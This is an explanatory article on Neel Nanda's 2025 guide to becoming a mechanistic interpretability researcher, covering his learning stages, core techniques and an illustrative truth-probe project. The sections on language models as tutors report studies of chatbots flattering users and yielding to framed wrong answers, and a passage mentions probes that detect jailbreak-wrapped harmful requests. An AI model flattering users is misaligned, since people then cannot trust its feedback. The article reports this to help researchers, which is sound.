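# Neel Nanda's 2025 guide to becoming a mechanistic interpretability researcher

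## What the guide is and how it says to begin

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to understand neural networks by examining the numbers inside them. In September 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published "How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher", a guide for people who want to enter the field. It appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites that carry much of the field's less academic work, with a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nanda assumes the reader knows basic Python and introductory machine learning and has no mentor yet. His advice, which he calls deliberately opinionated, is mainly to learn the bare minimum fast and pick up everything else while doing research.

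The field exists because nobody designs a neural network the way a programmer designs a program. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network's answers improve. When the trained network processes a prompt, it computes more numbers, called activations. Nanda told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that researchers can see all these numbers but don't know what any of them mean. He compares the work to biology, which also studies complicated things that nobody built to be understandable. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, he said he does this work partly because it is fun, and partly because it may become hard to tell whether a human-level system behaves well because it is aligned or because it has learned to deceive.

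Nanda entered mechanistic interpretability quickly and without a doctorate. According to his *About Me* page, he finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, spent a year on internships at AI safety groups, and then worked at the AI company Anthropic under Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field. He then did independent research before joining DeepMind. He also made TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research. A second 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours gives his age as 26 and says he had mentored about 50 people. MATS's *Neel Nanda* page gives about the same number for alumni he mentored through its research fellowship alone. He has therefore seen many beginners learn the field, but mostly ones who could ask him for help, which the guide's readers cannot do.

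The 2025 guide follows several shorter ones. Nanda and Smith wrote a "barebones" list of prerequisites whose hardest exercise was to code and train a tiny version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A note at the top of that list now points readers to "Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability", which Nanda's index of his posts, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, dates to 25 December 2022. Five weeks later he compressed those steps into the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, meant for a weekend hackathon. Nanda was already impatient with preparation in "Concrete Steps", which told learners to spend at least a third of their time writing code. After the basics, though, it left them to choose between building on a paper, attacking an open problem and reading around the field. The 2025 guide gives them a schedule and an order for learning skills.

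The guide also explains what research consists of, which Nanda had worked out that spring. It condenses four of Nanda's posts from a sequence. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) began the sequence on 26 April, and the three later posts cover research mindsets, research taste and writing papers.

His definition of the field has broadened over the same period. In the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* he described it as reverse-engineering neural networks, which he compared to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. In 2025 he includes any approach to understanding a model that uses its internals, meaning its weights and activations. He offers this as a working definition and admits that there is no consensus on one. It excludes work that uses the internals to control a model without explaining it, and "black box" interpretability, which studies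 only prompts and outputs. When a reader asked whether "mechanistic" required a causal explanation, Nanda answered that the word's meaning had drifted and that he treats rigour and the use of internals as separate axes.

The looser definition affects what a beginner studies. A simple classifier trained on a model's activations recovers no algorithm, so it would barely have counted under the older definition, but the 2025 guide lists it among the essentials. The looser definition also fits the move Nanda's team made away from ambitious reverse engineering, which he and his colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

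### The whole plan

Nanda divides the learner's progress into three stages. Stage 1 covers the basics and lasts a month at most. Stage 2 takes two to four weeks and consists of mini-projects, which are throwaway pieces of research lasting one to five days each. In Stage 3, the learner works in sprints of one to two weeks, reviews the project after each one, and drops it unless it is going really well. Longer projects develop from the sprints that go well. A full-time learner would therefore be doing some research by the fifth week and would start the first sprint by the beginning of the third month.

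A single research project has its own four phases, and *How I Think About My Research Process* attaches a goal to each:

- **Ideation:** choose a problem.
- **Exploration:** gain information, often without a definite hypothesis. Nanda's example of a starting point is as vague as asking what changes in a language model when its developers fine-tune it for chat.
- **Understanding:** find out whether a specific hypothesis is true. By now the vague question might have become whether chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the special marker that closes the user's turn.
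- **Distillation:** compress the findings into a few claims, with evidence that would persuade a sceptic, and write them up.

Mini-projects are for practising exploration and understanding. Nanda leaves ideation and distillation until Stage 3 because he sorts research skills by how long it takes a researcher to find out whether they used a skill well.

| Time until feedback | Examples of skills |
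|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting the result of one experiment |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding when to abandon a direction; recognising a bad idea without first doing the project |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

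People learn by acting and getting feedback, so they learn the skills in the top row much faster. For example, a learner who gets an experimental result every two hours gets twenty in a forty-hour week. If an idea takes three months to prove good or bad, the same learner gets only four results in a year. Those results are also hard to interpret at first, because a beginner whose project fails often can't tell whether the idea was bad or the code had a bug. Nanda doesn't spell out this last point, but it seems to be a large part of why he thinks the fast skills make a better base for learning the slow ones.

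Nanda includes slower skills within the fast ones, so the categories overlap more than the table suggests. Running an experiment takes minutes, but learning to notice a subtle bug, such as text split into the wrong units, takes days or weeks. Recognizing that a convincing result is an illusion is also a slow skill, even though interpreting a single result is a fast one. A beginner can therefore learn to produce plots quickly and still be bad at judging which ones to believe.

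Nanda puts ideation last, but every project needs an idea at the start, so he suggests that beginners "cheat" by taking a problem from a mentor, or by replicating a published paper and extending it a little. Someone else has then already judged that the question is worth asking and that the method works at least once. Repeating a paper's method on a newer model is about the easiest extension, because the learner can often reuse the original data. Applying the method to a new concept is harder, because the learner has to build the data. Nanda tells beginners to mostly ignore research taste, the experienced researcher's sense of which ideas are promising, for now.

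### Stage 1: the basics in a month

The month is full-time, about 200 hours. Nanda says part-timers can take longer and people with a head start should move on sooner. He sets the limit to prevent a mistake he associates with academic types, which is spending months reading papers before writing any code. He doesn't expect anyone to feel finished when the time is up. The goal is to know enough to learn the rest by doing research, returning to the basics whenever a gap shows up.

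Linear algebra is the only mathematics Nanda insists on. He says learners should be able to think fluently in vectors and matrices, know what it means to change basis, and understand the singular value decomposition, which breaks any matrix into simple stretches along perpendicular directions. A little probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus also helps. He advises against learning other mathematics, except for fun. The emphasis on linear algebra makes sense because a model's activations at any point form a long vector, and most of the methods below involve finding a meaningful direction in that vector space.

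Next, the learner codes a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a vector called the residual stream. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* describes each layer as reading from this stream and adding its output back. Attention heads move information between tokens, and small networks called MLPs then process the information at each token. Writing these parts by hand teaches the learner where to look in a model and what a change there can affect downstream.

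For the coding, Nanda recommends ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a four-to-five-week in-person bootcamp run by Callum McDougall. The whole curriculum is free, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026). It contains far more than a person can cover in a month, so Nanda recommends only parts of it. He suggests Chapter 1.1 for building the transformer and calls the first three sections of Chapter 1.2, on interpretability basics, essential. He then recommends the chapter on activation patching and parts of the one on sparse autoencoders. His selection has no chapter on linear probes, although he counts probes among the essential techniques. McDougall has since added probe exercises, in a batch of eight new exercise sets released on 27 February 2026. *New ARENA material* lists the probe exercises as 1.3.1, so the guide's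 chapter numbers may no longer match and searching by title is safer. Building a transformer is still the recommended prerequisite for all of the new sets.

The learner also needs one software library that gives access to a model's activations. Nanda suggests TransformerLens for models up to about nine billion parameters and nnsight for larger ones. Free Google Colab notebooks are enough to begin with, but he thinks people should soon learn to rent a graphics processor in the cloud. His advice on which open models to study and which chatbots to use as tutors throughout the month is dated September 2025, and he warns that the chatbot advice will quickly go out of date.

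### The four essential techniques

Nanda names four techniques that he says everyone should be able to code on a simple model such as GPT-2 Small. He is fine with learners looking things up or getting help from a language model, but he cares whether they can correctly explain the core of each technique to a friend.

**Activation patching** tests whether a particular part of a model matters for a particular behaviour. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on the French prompt and saves its activations. Then they run it on the Italian prompt, but at one layer and one token they overwrite the activation with the saved French one. If the model now answers "Paris", that spot was carrying the information about the country. To put a number on it, let d be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The effect of the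 patch is then

(d_patched − d_Italy) / (d_France − d_Italy),

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it switched the answer completely. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the information travels.

**Linear probes** test whether a model's activations contain a given piece of information. The researcher collects activations h from many prompts, labels each prompt (for example, as harmful or harmless), and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a study in which he and colleagues probed for harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, phrasings that stop a model from refusing. The probes still worked because the activations still contained the information that the request was harmful, and the jailbreak only kept that information from leading to a refusal. When the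 interviewer brought up a detection rate of 99.9%, Nanda called it technically true but said people would be more impressed than they should be. The probes detected harmful prompts, not harmful intentions in the model, and people had not yet had much chance to try to fool them.

Researchers can also easily fool themselves with probes. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so a linear classifier can almost always separate 64 labelled prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only the score on prompts kept out of training is informative, and even a good score there doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. One learning objective of Minneker's university lecture *Interpretability* (2026) is that probes give representational evidence, while patching gives causal evidence.

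**Sparse autoencoders** address a different problem, which is that the researcher may not know what to look for. A probe needs a concept and labels in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where there are thousands of fixed directions d and nearly all the coefficients f are zero for any given token. Ideally each direction stands for one concept, so the few that are active can be read as a list of what is going on. Beginners only need to write code that uses one of these. Training them is a specialist job, and open ones are available.

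The case for sparse autoencoders rests on the belief that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that belief is now in dispute. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay presented as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic evidence for this mixing and can mostly study a network's own neurons directly. If Cammarata is right, a newcomer could postpone sparse autoencoders more easily than the other three techniques.

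Researchers use **maximally activating dataset examples** to find out what a neuron or an autoencoder unit responds to. They run a large collection of texts or images through the model, record how strongly the unit activates on each, and look at the ones that activate it most. Early work on image models used this method to find neurons for curves and a famous neuron, which Cammarata discusses, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The method can mislead because the strongest examples may fit a pattern more neatly than the rest. A unit whose strongest examples are all about France may respond to something else at moderate strength, and most of its activations are moderate.

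### The steering-vector exercise

Nanda lists steering vectors as nice to have, and his definition of the field excludes steering a model without explaining it. He still builds his main coding exercise on steering, presumably because it makes the learner read activations, change them and measure the result within an afternoon or so.

The task is to make GPT-2 Small sound happier. It goes like this:

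1. Have a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run all 64 through GPT-2 Small and record the residual stream at a middle layer, for instance the sixth of its twelve.
3. Average the activations from the happy prompts, average those from the sad prompts, and subtract: v = mean(h_happy) − mean(h_sad). Whatever the two sets share, such as being short English sentences, roughly cancels, and what remains should point from sad to happy.
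4. Let GPT-2 Small continue some new prompts while adding a multiple of v to the residual stream at that layer: h' = h + αv.
5. Have a language model rate how happy the continuations are, and check that the ratings rise.

One of his two warnings is to exclude the first token of every prompt when averaging, because attention heads tend to put unused attention on that token and its activation is often enormous. Suppose it is fifty times as large as a normal one and about the same in every prompt. If the happy prompts average ten tokens and the sad ones twelve, the first token makes up a tenth of one average and a twelfth of the other. The subtraction then leaves 50 × (1/10 − 1/12), or about 0.8 of a normal activation, that reflects prompt length rather than mood. That could easily be bigger than the happiness signal.

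The other warning is to try many values of α, because the steered model's behaviour depends heavily on it. The text hardly changes if α is too small, and becomes gibberish, which isn't worth rating, if α is too large. It makes sense to start from α = 0, which gives the unsteered score, and to read the continuations as well as the ratings. A negative α should make the text sadder, which is an easy way to check the direction of v. Another check, which Nanda's exercise doesn't ask for, is to add a random vector of the same length. If that also raises the happiness score, v has not been shown to mean anything.

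### Reading, and what the month leaves out

Nanda wants learners to fit papers in around the coding, skimming most of them, often just the abstract or a language model's summary, and putting serious effort into very few. They should read at least one closely from beginning to end, write their own summary of it, and work out what problem it addresses and why anyone cared about it. He thinks close reading is worth practising because any real project has a handful of papers that the researcher must know well, and a beginner who extends a published result needs this skill from the first day of Stage 2.

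Nanda leaves large-scale software engineering out of the month. The curriculum is meant for independent research, and he thinks the coding it teaches is often good enough for an academic lab. Most industry labs require considerably more, because their researchers share one large codebase with hundreds of colleagues, and learning to work in one takes much longer than 200 hours.

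## Mini-projects for exploring a problem and testing a hypothesis

After the month of basics, Nanda wants learners to spend two to four weeks on mini-projects. At the end of each one, he wants them to spend at least an hour reviewing what they tried, what worked, which mistakes they made and what they would do differently. The review matters because the lessons are the only lasting result of a throwaway project that nobody will read. They can add up quickly, since four full-time weeks have room for four to twenty projects.

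### Choosing a project

Nanda suggests two kinds of starter project. In an understanding-heavy project, the learner takes a well-studied topic and tests a specific hypothesis about it. For example, they could use a newer model to repeat "Refusal is mediated by a single direction", a paper on how chat models decline harmful requests. In an exploration-heavy project, the learner picks something curious and tries to understand it. For example, they could try as many methods as possible to find the secret word that Bartosz Cywiński trained into each of a set of "taboo" models. This is good practice because a guess is either right or wrong, which is rare in exploratory work. Nanda wants everyone to do some exploration-heavy projects because the style is often less familiar.

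The most common mistake Nanda sees when beginners choose a project is looking for the best one. He thinks they won't find it, and that they will have better ideas once they have done something. He also warns them not to get attached to their first project, which they probably chose badly, and not to jump between ideas so fast that they never learn to get unstuck. Projects that need a lot of computing power or build on highly technical papers are poor choices at this stage, and novelty doesn't matter yet.

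### Exploration: learning as much as possible per hour

Nanda says that researchers often spend more than half of a project figuring out what is happening and what the plan should be, though newcomers often feel that they should always have a plan. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he explains that junior researchers get stuck early on because they believe they should already be testing a hypothesis, and feel bad that they have no obvious next step, when they are still exploring.

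Even without a plan, the goal of exploration is to gain as much information as possible per unit of time. Nanda thinks a learner whose experiments run quickly should make a new plot every few minutes. Before running any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes, they should look for a faster way to learn the same thing. Suppose activation patching at all 32 layers of a model, on 10,000 prompts, would take four hours. Patching every fourth layer on 200 prompts would take about a minute, and would probably show which layers to examine more closely.

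Nanda also gives rough limits for changing course, which are looser for the longer projects of Stage 3:

| Project | Sign of trouble | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-project | Two hours without learning anything | Switch to another approach |
| Mini-project | Two or three approaches were dead ends | Feel free to pick another problem |
| Longer project | Five hours without learning anything new | Probably try a different approach |
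| Longer project | Two days without learning anything new | Seriously consider doing something else |

A learner who hits three dead ends of two hours each has spent six hours, and can reasonably abandon a mini-project on its first day. Always trying another approach before switching to another problem gives the learner practice at being stuck, which people miss when they jump between ideas. In longer projects, Nanda adds a timer every hour or two as a reminder to check whether the current anomaly is worth so much attention.

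Nanda thinks feeling stuck is largely a lack of skill, and he suggests gathering more information. The learner can read the model's answers and its chain of thought, change the prompt, read examples from the dataset, train a probe, look at a sparse autoencoder or try a steering vector. They can also use the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. If none of this appeals, Nanda suggests setting a timer for five minutes and listing things to be curious about, or possible explanations for whatever is confusing. He also thinks it's fine to spend half a day learning missing background.

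Nanda recommends keeping a log of all findings and a separate "highlights" document for the most interesting ones, to make connections between them easier to spot. He also advises learners to assume, while exploring, that the correct explanation is probably one they haven't thought of yet.

### Understanding: trying to prove yourself wrong

Exploration produces hunches, for example that a model represents the days of the week as a circle. The learner then has to find out whether the hunch is true, and Nanda warns that feeling convinced is very different from being right. He suggests spending five minutes listing ways the hypothesis could be false before testing it. He also suggests writing out the best possible case for it to see where the argument feels weak, and listing other explanations for what the learner has already seen.

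The next step is to turn these doubts into experiments. Suppose a probe appears to detect harmful requests, but many of the harmful prompts contain words like "bomb". The probe may only be detecting alarming words. Testing it on more prompts of the same sort won't separate the two explanations, because both predict a high score. A harmless question about how bomb disposal teams train is a much better test, because the probe should flag it only if it is detecting alarming words.

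*How I Think About My Research Process* defines a great experiment as one that distinguishes between several plausible hypotheses, confirms a prediction that wasn't obvious, and is practical to run. Nanda tries to find such experiments by imagining a world where the hypothesis is true and working out what else would follow. He doesn't know how to teach this skill except through experience, though he thinks it helps to study the key experiments in papers one admires. He also advises learners to keep a running document of what they believe, with the evidence for each item, and to expect to slip back into exploration when a result makes no sense.

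### Why exciting results deserve more doubt

Nanda says that an exciting result is even more likely to be false than an ordinary one, because most true results aren't exciting but a fair number of false ones are. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how this works. Suppose that 20% of a learner's results are true, and that 10% of the true results look exciting, compared with 30% of the false ones. Then

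P(true | exciting) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.02 / 0.26 ≈ 8%.

Out of 1,000 results, 200 are true and 20 of those look exciting. Of the 800 false results, 240 look exciting. So only 20 of the 260 exciting results are true.

The argument depends on false results looking exciting more often than true ones do. If the two rates were equal, an exciting result would be true 20% of the time, like any other result. If we swap the original rates, so that 30% of true results and 10% of false ones look exciting, the figure rises to 43%. The claim still holds when most results are true. If 80% were true and the original rates held, an exciting result would be true 57% of the time, compared with 80% for results overall.

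Nanda gives no data for this assumption. It seems right for bugs and badly built datasets, which can produce effects of any size, whereas real effects are often modest. It is less obviously right for random noise, which is less likely to produce a large, clean effect than a small one.

The same arithmetic shows why one check isn't enough. Suppose 90% of true results pass a test, but so do 20% of false ones. Of the 260 exciting results, 18 true and 48 false ones pass, so 27% of the results that pass are true. A second, independent test of the same quality raises this to 63%.

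### Truth probes on a newer model, in three days

One project Nanda suggests is repeating the truth probes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) on a more modern model. Marks and Tegmark found evidence that large enough language models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a single direction. They only studied LLaMA-2 models, but later work gives some reason to expect the finding to carry over. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer toy transformer that developed such a direction because true statements tended to appear near other true statements in its training data. Newer models presumably learn from text with the same tendency.

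The schedule below is an illustration, and so are all the learner's results. The findings attributed to Marks and Tegmark are real.

The learner spends day 1 exploring. They pick Gemma 4 12B, a recent open model from Google, and download the original datasets. One dataset contains statements like "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", half of them true. For the false statements, Marks and Tegmark sampled countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so that a probe couldn't do well just by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually true. The learner first asks the model about some of the cities, because a probe can't find knowledge the model doesn't have.

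The learner next has to choose where to read the activations. Marks and Tegmark used patching to find that their models gathered information about the whole statement at the full stop. But their largest model did this for the city statements and not for statements about Spanish words, so Gemma might not do it. The learner plots the activations at the full stop for every fourth layer and colours each point by whether its statement is true. The colours mix in the early layers and form two clusters by the middle ones.

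The learner then builds the simplest probe in the paper, a difference in means. Its direction θ is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones, as in the steering-vector exercise. The learner subtracts the dataset's average activation from each statement's activation to get h, and classifies the statement as true if θ·h is positive. The probe is right on 97% of the held-out statements, which make up 20% of the dataset. The learner's excitement about this result is, by Nanda's argument, a reason to worry about it.

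Day 2 is for understanding. Five minutes spent listing ways the hypothesis could be wrong gives two other explanations for what the probe detects. It might detect that a city and a country are closely associated, or that the sentence is probable text. The city statements can't rule out either explanation. Among these statements, the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.85.

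Negated statements can distinguish a probe for truth from one for association or one for probability. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but Paris and France are closely associated, and "France" is also the model's most probable ending. A truth probe should still score well on such statements, while the other two should score below 50%, as the learner's probe does at 31%.

The learner may have read too early a layer, so the hypothesis could still be right even though this result seems to refute it. In the original paper, the direction from false to true for the city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and eventually aligned. When the learner repeats the test at later layers, the score rises to about 50% and then to 85%.

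To improve the probe, the learner trains it on the city statements and their negations together. Association now correlates with truth in half of the data and with falsehood in the other half, so it mostly cancels out of θ. Marks and Tegmark also found that training on statements and their opposites helped their probes generalise. The new probe gets 92% on Spanish translations and 89% on negated translations, neither of which it saw in training.

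On day 3, the learner tries to break the hypothesis that the probe detects truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements are too uncontroversial to separate truth from common belief, so the learner collects 40 widely believed falsehoods, such as "Bats are blind", and 40 truths that most people would doubt. The model labels all 80 correctly when asked. A probe for truth should score near 100% on these statements, and a probe for common belief near 0%. The learner's probe gets 48 right. Guessing would give 40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the result fits neither prediction and is hard to tell from chance. The learner records it as inconclusive and moves on.

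In the afternoon they test whether the model uses the direction θ. They ask it to label false statements, add θ to the activations at the full stop, and see how far its answers move towards "TRUE". When Marks and Tegmark did this with a difference in means from the city statements, LLaMA-2-13B's answers moved 77% of the way. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, moved them only 13% of the way, although the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well.

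This test also needs a control. Marks and Tegmark computed another direction from text unrelated to facts, by comparing probable last words with improbable ones, and it moved the answers 70% of the way. They suspected this was because truth and probability almost coincide in the Spanish statements they were testing on, but they left the question open. The learner should therefore also try a probability direction and a random direction of the same length, and repeat the causal test on negated statements. The learner spends the last hour on the review, where the most useful lesson might be to compare layers before interpreting any single score.

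### Language models as tutors and critics

Nanda expected his recommendations of language models for learning to date quickly, and they have. He named Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5 Thinking, whereas *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) already tests Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. His general advice is to pay for a strong model if possible, give it the relevant paper or code, and learn actively, for example by summarising a paper and asking for criticism, or by requesting coding exercises with blank functions to fill in. For tutorials like ARENA, he allows learners to use a browser chatbot only as a tutor, without copying code.

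The best evidence for that restriction came out after the guide. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers completed two tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and a random half were given a chat assistant. That half scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and was not significantly faster. Among those with the assistant, according to InfoQ (2026), people who asked conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while people who had it write their code scored below 40%. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so part of that gap may reflect differences between the people themselves. One group generated code first, then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%, so Nanda's ban on copying may be stricter than a disciplined learner needs.

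The assistant was GPT-4o, which Nanda was already telling people to avoid. A current model would probably save more time, so the finding on speed may no longer hold. I expect the loss of learning to persist, since a stronger assistant leaves less for the learner to work out.

 

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse once they had to work without it. The form of the help matters too. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners with a structured, interactive tutor gained about 0.56 standard deviations more than learners with a plain assistant. Their advantage over learners whose chatbot was prompted to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance, so a good prompt may be enough.

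Learners also need honest criticism, and chatbots tend to flatter. Nanda suggests pretending that someone else did the work and wording the prompt so that the chatbot agrees with the user by criticizing it, as in "I saw someone claiming this, but it seems pretty dumb to me." He warned Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, that the responses to harsher prompts can be brutal. In response to one, a chatbot gave him feedback on a blog post under headings such as "Air of Arrogance". A milder prompt says that a friend has asked for honest feedback.

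Models still flattered users in 2026, but in a different way. Parikh asked 106 models about personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Many newer models agreed less when the user added "right?", but saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking raised agreement in 105 of the 106, by 24 percentage points on average. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on factual questions. Accuracy fell by 29 points when the prompt presented a wrong answer as what "we think", and by 16 points when it credited the answer to an unnamed expert.

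Attributing work to someone else is therefore not enough. It probably helps a little, since *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models defer more to opinions stated in the first person than in the third. But Nanda's prompts also state a negative opinion, and a model that defers to opinions may agree with that one and find faults in correct work. He suggested to Wiblin running a brutal prompt and a gentler one side by side. The learner can then check each alleged fault against the paper or the code.

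### Language models as programmers

Once the goal is research, Nanda thinks it is a mistake not to make language models a core part of coding, and he gives them much of the credit for how quickly his MATS scholars improved. He recommended Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, over Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs with less supervision, because Cursor made it easier to read what the AI had written. He found Claude Code tempting but bad for learning, and kept it for throwaway work and first drafts.

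The choice of product has dated more than the reason for it. Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to test an idea by building a clumsy version or asking a student to, and now gets a first answer from Claude Code with almost no effort. A mini-project is mostly a series of first answers, so a learner who refused to use agents would now get much less information per hour. But Papailiopoulos can tell when a first answer looks wrong, a skill that beginners do mini-projects partly to learn. Agents' work is also easier to read in Jupyter notebooks, where code sits next to its results. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of interpretability research with agents, and the most important tool the company found was one that lets agents work in these notebooks.

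As a last safeguard, Nanda advises learners who want to write up a result to re-implement key experiments by hand if an AI wrote most of the code, to catch any bugs. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, takes a similar view based on a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, arguing that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. Re-implementing an experiment often takes little time. For example, the truth probe needs only two averages, a subtraction and a dot product. A learner can write these in a few minutes and compare the resulting scores with the agent's on the same statements.

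## Research taste, longer projects and choosing a topic

The learner moves gradually into stage 3 by taking on larger projects and starting to choose problems and write up results. After each one- to two-week sprint, they spend an hour or two reviewing it much as they would a mini-project, but also ask which skills improved. They then decide whether to continue the project. Nanda's default is to switch unless the current project feels truly promising.

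He chose this default because early projects still fail often, and beginners get stuck in failing projects they can't bear to give up. A learner who has to justify continuing is less likely to keep going for months out of habit.

The rule's drawback is that two weeks may be too short to recognise a good project. As an invented example, suppose one project in five is good, each takes twelve weeks to finish, and the learner has twenty-four weeks. Without sprints, they finish two projects and have a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance that at least one is good. With two-week sprints, they can try up to seven projects and still have time to finish the last one. If they recognise half of the good ones at the review and never mistake a bad one for good, each sprint has a 10% chance of finding a project worth finishing, so the chance of finding one in seven tries is 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%. The learner does better with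 sprints, even though they abandon half of the good projects they try. But if they recognise only a quarter of the good ones, the chance falls to 30%, and they would do better to finish whatever they started.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 statement by Nanda's team, describes a project that the rule might have stopped. Christina Lu, working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, started from the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chat model is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the main axis along which the activations varied seemed to track how assistant-like the model was. They could then test whether holding the model at the assistant end makes it harder to jailbreak. Nanda and his colleagues concede that the project might have gone nowhere if Lu had looked for a concrete task from the beginning.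 They think Lindsey's team can relax the rule because it has great taste and early access to new frontier models, where there is a high chance of finding something interesting. They don't expect many of their readers to have these advantages.

Nanda's team follows nearly the same rule. It aims to see a good sign within two weeks, and it advises anyone who wants longer to set a single fixed extension. It also suggests discussing the decision with somebody outside the project. That seems especially useful for beginners, since knowing when to abandon a direction is one of the slower skills to learn.

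### What research taste is

Nanda defines research taste as the bundle of intuitions, built up through experience, that lets a researcher come up with good ideas, predict which ideas are promising and have conviction in good directions. He divides it into three parts:

- **Intuition** is the quick feeling of excitement, boredom or suspicion about an idea or a result.
- **A conceptual framework** is deep knowledge of the field and the principles behind it.
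- **The strategic picture** is a sense of which problems matter, what people have already tried and what would count as new.

Suppose a learner wants to use a sparse autoencoder to detect sarcasm. An experienced researcher might immediately find the idea boring. Their reasons would come from their conceptual framework (sarcasm is easy to label, and a linear probe would probably do better) and their strategic picture (many papers have already applied autoencoders to one more task).

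Research taste is slow to learn because it can take months to find out whether an idea is good, so Nanda lets beginners borrow their early ideas and ignore taste at first. They will also learn it much faster with a mentor, but many don't have one yet.

Good taste often shows up as conviction in a research direction, but Nanda warns that novices often develop this conviction well before they learn not to be confident in bad ideas. He thinks it can be a good lesson to pursue something that feels certain to be epic, once or twice, and find out that it isn't. The lesson is quickest to learn during mini-projects, when it takes a few days. In Stage 3, the same overconfidence can make the sprint rule ineffective, because a novice may feel that every project is truly promising.

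### Exercises for learning it faster

To practise having ideas, Nanda suggests spending at least an hour writing down at least 20 in a blank document, without worrying about quality. It helps to have kept a list of anything odd or confusing from earlier sprints and from papers. The learner and a mentor then score each idea out of ten separately, and discuss any large differences. For example, the learner might give 8 to a steering vector that makes a model more concise, while the mentor gives it 2 because one line in the prompt would do the same job. Scoring 20 ideas takes an afternoon, whereas testing each in a two-week sprint would take 40 weeks.

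A learner without a mentor can still sort the list by gut feeling. For the top few ideas, Nanda suggests asking what success would look like, what skills and computing power the project needs, and how it compares with the closest earlier work. He also suggests asking how surprising it would be to work on the idea for a month and find nothing interesting.

In another exercise, the learner writes down questions before meeting a mentor, predicts the mentor's answers, and asks about any answer they didn't expect. This gives them feedback within the hour, but it only shows whether they agree with the mentor, who may be wrong. Nanda says many mentors have poor taste, or taste that doesn't suit this field.

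Learners can do a similar exercise with papers, without a mentor. They read the introduction, predict the methods and main results, and then compare their predictions with the rest of the paper. They may have to stop partway through the introduction, because many machine learning papers give their results there. Papers also over-represent projects that worked, so the exercise probably teaches people more about recognising good ideas than bad ones.

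### Standards for work that others will read

Nanda's standards for publishable work mostly guard against results that look stronger than they are. A researcher who shows only the clearest texts that activate a neuron can make the neuron's behavior look more consistent than it is. He therefore wants write-ups to include some randomly selected examples, in an appendix if space is short.

He also wants researchers to compare a method with whatever people would otherwise use. A steering vector, for example, has to work better than a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. In the illustrative truth-probe project, the probe labelled 48 of 80 contested statements correctly, but the model labelled all 80 correctly when asked, so asking the model was the better way to detect truth. The comparison also has to be fair. If researchers try fifty settings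 for their own method and one for the alternative, their method may do better only because they put more effort into tuning it.

For a method with several parts, Nanda recommends removing one part at a time to see whether the method still works. RMU, a technique for making models forget dangerous knowledge, shows why. Its inventors thought it relied on a meaningful steering vector, but later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well, because the vector only had to be large enough to break the model.

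Finally, Nanda asks researchers to keep a record, which can be informal, of which results they obtained before forming a claim and which they obtained after. Suppose a learner tests 20 neurons for a link with deception, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Even if none of the neurons is linked to deception, the chance of at least one false hit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the learner names one neuron in advance, the chance of a false hit on it is 5%. Nanda also respects people who publish carefully analysed negative results.

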